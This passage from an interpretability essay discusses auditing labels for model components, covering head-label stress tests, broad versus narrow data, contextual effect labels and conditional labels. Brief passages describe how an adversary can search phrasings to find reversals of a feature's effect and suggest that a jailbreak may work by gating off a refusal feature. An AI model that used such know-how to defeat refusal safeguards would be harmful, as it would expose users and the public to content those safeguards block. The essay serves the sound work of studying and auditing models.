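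The limit applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test prompts, so it may not hold for other languages, longer conversations or a new style of request. It is even less useful against an adversary, who can search for the exceptions. If one phrasing in 1,000 reverses the feature's effect, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it, but someone who tries 5,000 phrasings has a 99% chance of finding at least one. An audit can include inputs found by such a search, but they belong in a separate row, because the share of them that reverse the effect doesn't show how often reversals happen in normal use.

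### A stress test for head labels

A role record can show that removing a component makes a certain answer less likely, but a label often implies more than that. For example, "addition head" suggests that the head causes the model to add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested claims like this on attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The five task families were arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

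Quirke used four tests:

1. **Ablation.** Does removing the head damage performance on the task?
2. **Decoding.** Can a simple classifier read the type of task from the head's output?
3. **Restoration.** Does putting the head's normal output back repair the damage on the same prompt?
4. **Transfer.** Does moving the head's output to another prompt make the model perform the first prompt's computation?

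In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on clock times and by at most 0.486 nats on the other families. Restoring the most important head's output on the prompt tokens reversed 82% of the damage from removing it.

Quirke then took that head's output from a question about adding time and inserted it into a matching question about subtracting time. This made the first question's answer more likely, by 1.209 nats. The increase was larger, 1.338 nats, when both questions asked for the same computation, so the head seems to have carried broad information about the first prompt rather than an instruction to add.

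Another check, the same-answer control, tests whether the head carries an answer instead of a computation. Suppose an experimenter moves a head's output from "8 + 2" into "8 − 2", and "10" becomes more likely. The head may have carried either "add" or "10". The control repeats the experiment with the head's output from a different computation that has the same answer, such as "5 × 2". If "10" becomes just as likely, the first experiment is not evidence that the head carries addition.

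Quirke lists six single heads and two sets of five heads that passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the transfer test. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family, with 25 prompts in each family. Most of these results lack confidence intervals.

The transfer test may also have been unable to detect a computation in these heads. As a check, Quirke injected into Qwen a direction already known to carry a task. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The head tests used prompts that already specified a task, so, as Quirke also notes, the failures don't prove that the heads carry no computation.

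In a further experiment, Quirke added a direction that separated plus from minus in problems such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*. None of 32 replies gave the other operation's answer, for an upper limit of 10.9%. (This uses a stricter two-sided interval, which would give 1.2% for 300 prompts.)

A label's failure to transfer is a reason to record which tests it has passed, even though that failure isn't a reversal. For example, "removing this head makes clock-time answers less likely" is a safer entry than "this head selects addition".

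### Broad and narrow data

A record can also mislead if all its prompts come from the task that first drew attention to the component. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a record can leave out. It uses Anthropic's tool of the same name, which displays what an attention head does across a large sample of text, to study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

One of these heads was already known for measuring line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. On broad data, it also links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split. These behaviours were clearly separate in the head's activations. Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not seen this limit in its attention patterns on ordinary text or in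 their analysis of individual examples. An auditor who tested only 1776 and 1945 would also have missed it.

Another head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but in broad data, none of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think its single general role is to find the earlier content that the model is about to repeat. The labels from narrow data were therefore incomplete for the first head and too specific for the second.

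The examples from Luger and colleagues show why a role record should include randomly chosen ordinary text alongside task prompts. The researchers mostly studied where heads attend and what they write. They didn't measure whether removing a head helps on some inputs and harms on others, so their examples aren't evidence of reversals.

### Describing how the context changes an effect

A role record shows where the sign changes but not why. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, proposes a set of labels that could help explain the change. Oh designed the labels for the input variables of models that use tabular data, such as a person's age and smoking status in a model that predicts medical charges.

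The method compares the input of interest with a background row of data. It measures three effects for each variable:

- *a*, the effect alone: the change from putting only this variable's value into the background row
- *b*, the effect in context: the change from having this variable's own value instead of the background value in the full input
- *c*, the effect of the rest: the change from putting every other value into the background row

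The interaction is *b* − *a*. Oh averages these effects over many background rows and then assigns a label. These made-up values illustrate the five labels for variables that have an effect:

| Label | Alone (*a*) | In context (*b*) | The rest (*c*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone | +1 | +1 | Any value |
| Amplified | +0.2 | +1 | Any value |
| Redundant | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gated | +1 | 0 | 0 |
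| Reversed | +1 | −2 | Any value |

A sixth label, "inactive", applies when both *a* and *b* are negligible.

Distinguishing redundant features from gated ones would be useful for safety. Suppose removing a refusal feature makes no difference on a harmful prompt. If the feature is redundant, something else can cause the refusal without it. If it's gated, the context has switched off its influence and nothing has replaced it, which might be how a jailbreak works. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these cases because it measures only *b*, which is zero in both.

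Oh tested the labels on synthetic functions with known logic. Labels for models fitted to data from these functions matched the labels for the true functions about 95% of the time. When the threshold for counting an effect as relevant was one-tenth as large, agreement fell to between 60% and 70%. In a separate test, the method correctly identified only about three quarters of gated and redundant cases.

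Four things would have to change before auditors could use these labels for components inside a language model.

Auditors would need to run the model normally on the prompt of interest and on a background prompt, then run each prompt again with the component's output taken from the other. These two swaps are the two versions of activation patching that Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared. Auditors would label the component in the earlier toy example "reversed", because its effect changes sign when its partner is switched on.

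Tokens in two prompts often don't line up the way columns in a table do. The background prompt would need a matching position for the component's output, and the output measure would have to make sense on both prompts.

**Related components.** Oh warns that swapping one of several correlated variables can create unrealistic combinations. This would be a constant problem inside a transformer, where later components use the outputs of earlier ones. Near-duplicates can also get misleading labels. When one variable was nearly a copy of another, one type of model mostly ignored the copy, which was labeled "inactive" in 72% of cases. The same could easily happen to a backup head.

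To validate the labels, researchers would need to test them on transformers whose mechanisms they already know. Many existing test models wouldn't be suitable because they have no measurable interactions.

Even then, "reversed" would differ from effect reversal. Oh's label compares a variable's effect alone with its effect in context on a single input, while effect reversal compares effects in context across inputs. A head that copies "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another could be standalone on both, but raise Mary's lead on the first and lower it on the second.

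The interaction can also change sign while the total effect does not. In Oh's insurance model, smoking alone raised a smoker's predicted charges by about $18,800 on average. The interaction with context added about $7,200 for smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30 and subtracted about $8,800 for other smokers. The total effect was about +$26,000 for the first group and +$10,000 for the second, so smoking raised the prediction in both.

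### Fixed labels, conditional labels and underlying rules

When a component's role depends on the input, researchers could keep a fixed label and state its scope, as in "raises refusal of direct harmful requests in English". Such a label is short, useful and easy to test. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this approach in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, although they don't discuss labels for components. They accept that safety cases rely on simplifications, which they call "felicitous falsehoods", and ask developers to show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. The refusal label might be true enough for a decision about direct harmful requests, but not for one about a storytelling app.

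Fixed labels work best for components whose signs stay the same across inputs, and engineers can select for such components, as JuICE's consistency filter does. But people may repeat a label and forget which inputs it applies to. For example, a developer who finds a "refusal feature" in a database may never see the prompts used to choose that name.

A conditional label states a component's role and the conditions under which it holds. Wang uses such labels, defining writers and cancellers for a particular model, task and output measure. But people choose the conditions, and these may not match any distinction the model makes. In the worked example, the feature didn't reverse on 14% of the fictional requests, so "framed as fiction" is probably only a rough proxy for whatever determines the sign of its effect.

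The most ambitious option is to look for a rule or a smaller unit that explains both signs. Copy suppression is an example of such a rule, and a gated neuron can be divided into two halves that serve as smaller units. Luger and colleagues hope to split attention heads in a similar way, into "attentional features". They expect the three behaviours of the line-width head to become three separate features, but they haven't yet split it.

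A unit that looks consistent across inputs might not be the one that drives the output. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked attention heads once by how much they affected the answer and once by how consistently they represented a concept across prompt formats. The top 20 heads in the two rankings barely overlapped. If an audit proposes replacing a head with a smaller unit, it therefore needs to run the same signed ablations on that unit as on the head.

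A good rule is better than a list of conditions because it also predicts a component's role on new inputs. But researchers have found few such rules, and auditors can't wait for one, so listing the conditions is the most practical default for now. A fixed label is reasonable if the application restricts inputs to those the label covers.

### Can conditions rescue any label?

A serious objection to conditional labels is that adding conditions can make any label fit any result. For example, Wang's cancellers oppose the right answer on number rules, but one group of them supports it on antonyms. Someone could revise the label to say that the cancellers oppose right answers on number tasks and support them on vocabulary tasks. The revised label would fit both results, but only because the person revising it already knew the antonym result.

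The best reply is to require researchers to write down the expected sign for untested kinds of input before running the ablations. The amended canceller label would have failed this test, because the cancellers still opposed the right answer on country capitals, another vocabulary task.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a similar practice for the whole field. Researchers would test each core assumption behind a causal claim, show how the conclusion would change if the assumption were false, or state what finding would count against it. Of the ten well-known papers they checked, none included a direct test and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. They chose these papers deliberately, so the results don't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 papers had a section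 on these assumptions, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as titles.

The held-out set has to include new kinds of input, not just new prompts of the same kind. The signs of Wang's groups stayed the same on five further samples of number prompts in every setting, but these results didn't predict the signs on antonyms. Auditors should choose the new kinds of input, rather than leaving the choice to the people who proposed the label.

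Getting a few signs right may also be weak evidence. Random guessing would predict five out of five signs correctly about 3% of the time. But if a component's effect is positive on 80% of the kinds of input that auditors might choose, always predicting a positive sign would succeed 33% of the time. The test should therefore include kinds of input for which the conditional label predicts a reversal and the fixed label does not. The earlier prediction that GPT-2's head 10.7 should help on some prompts with a second "Mary" is a good example.
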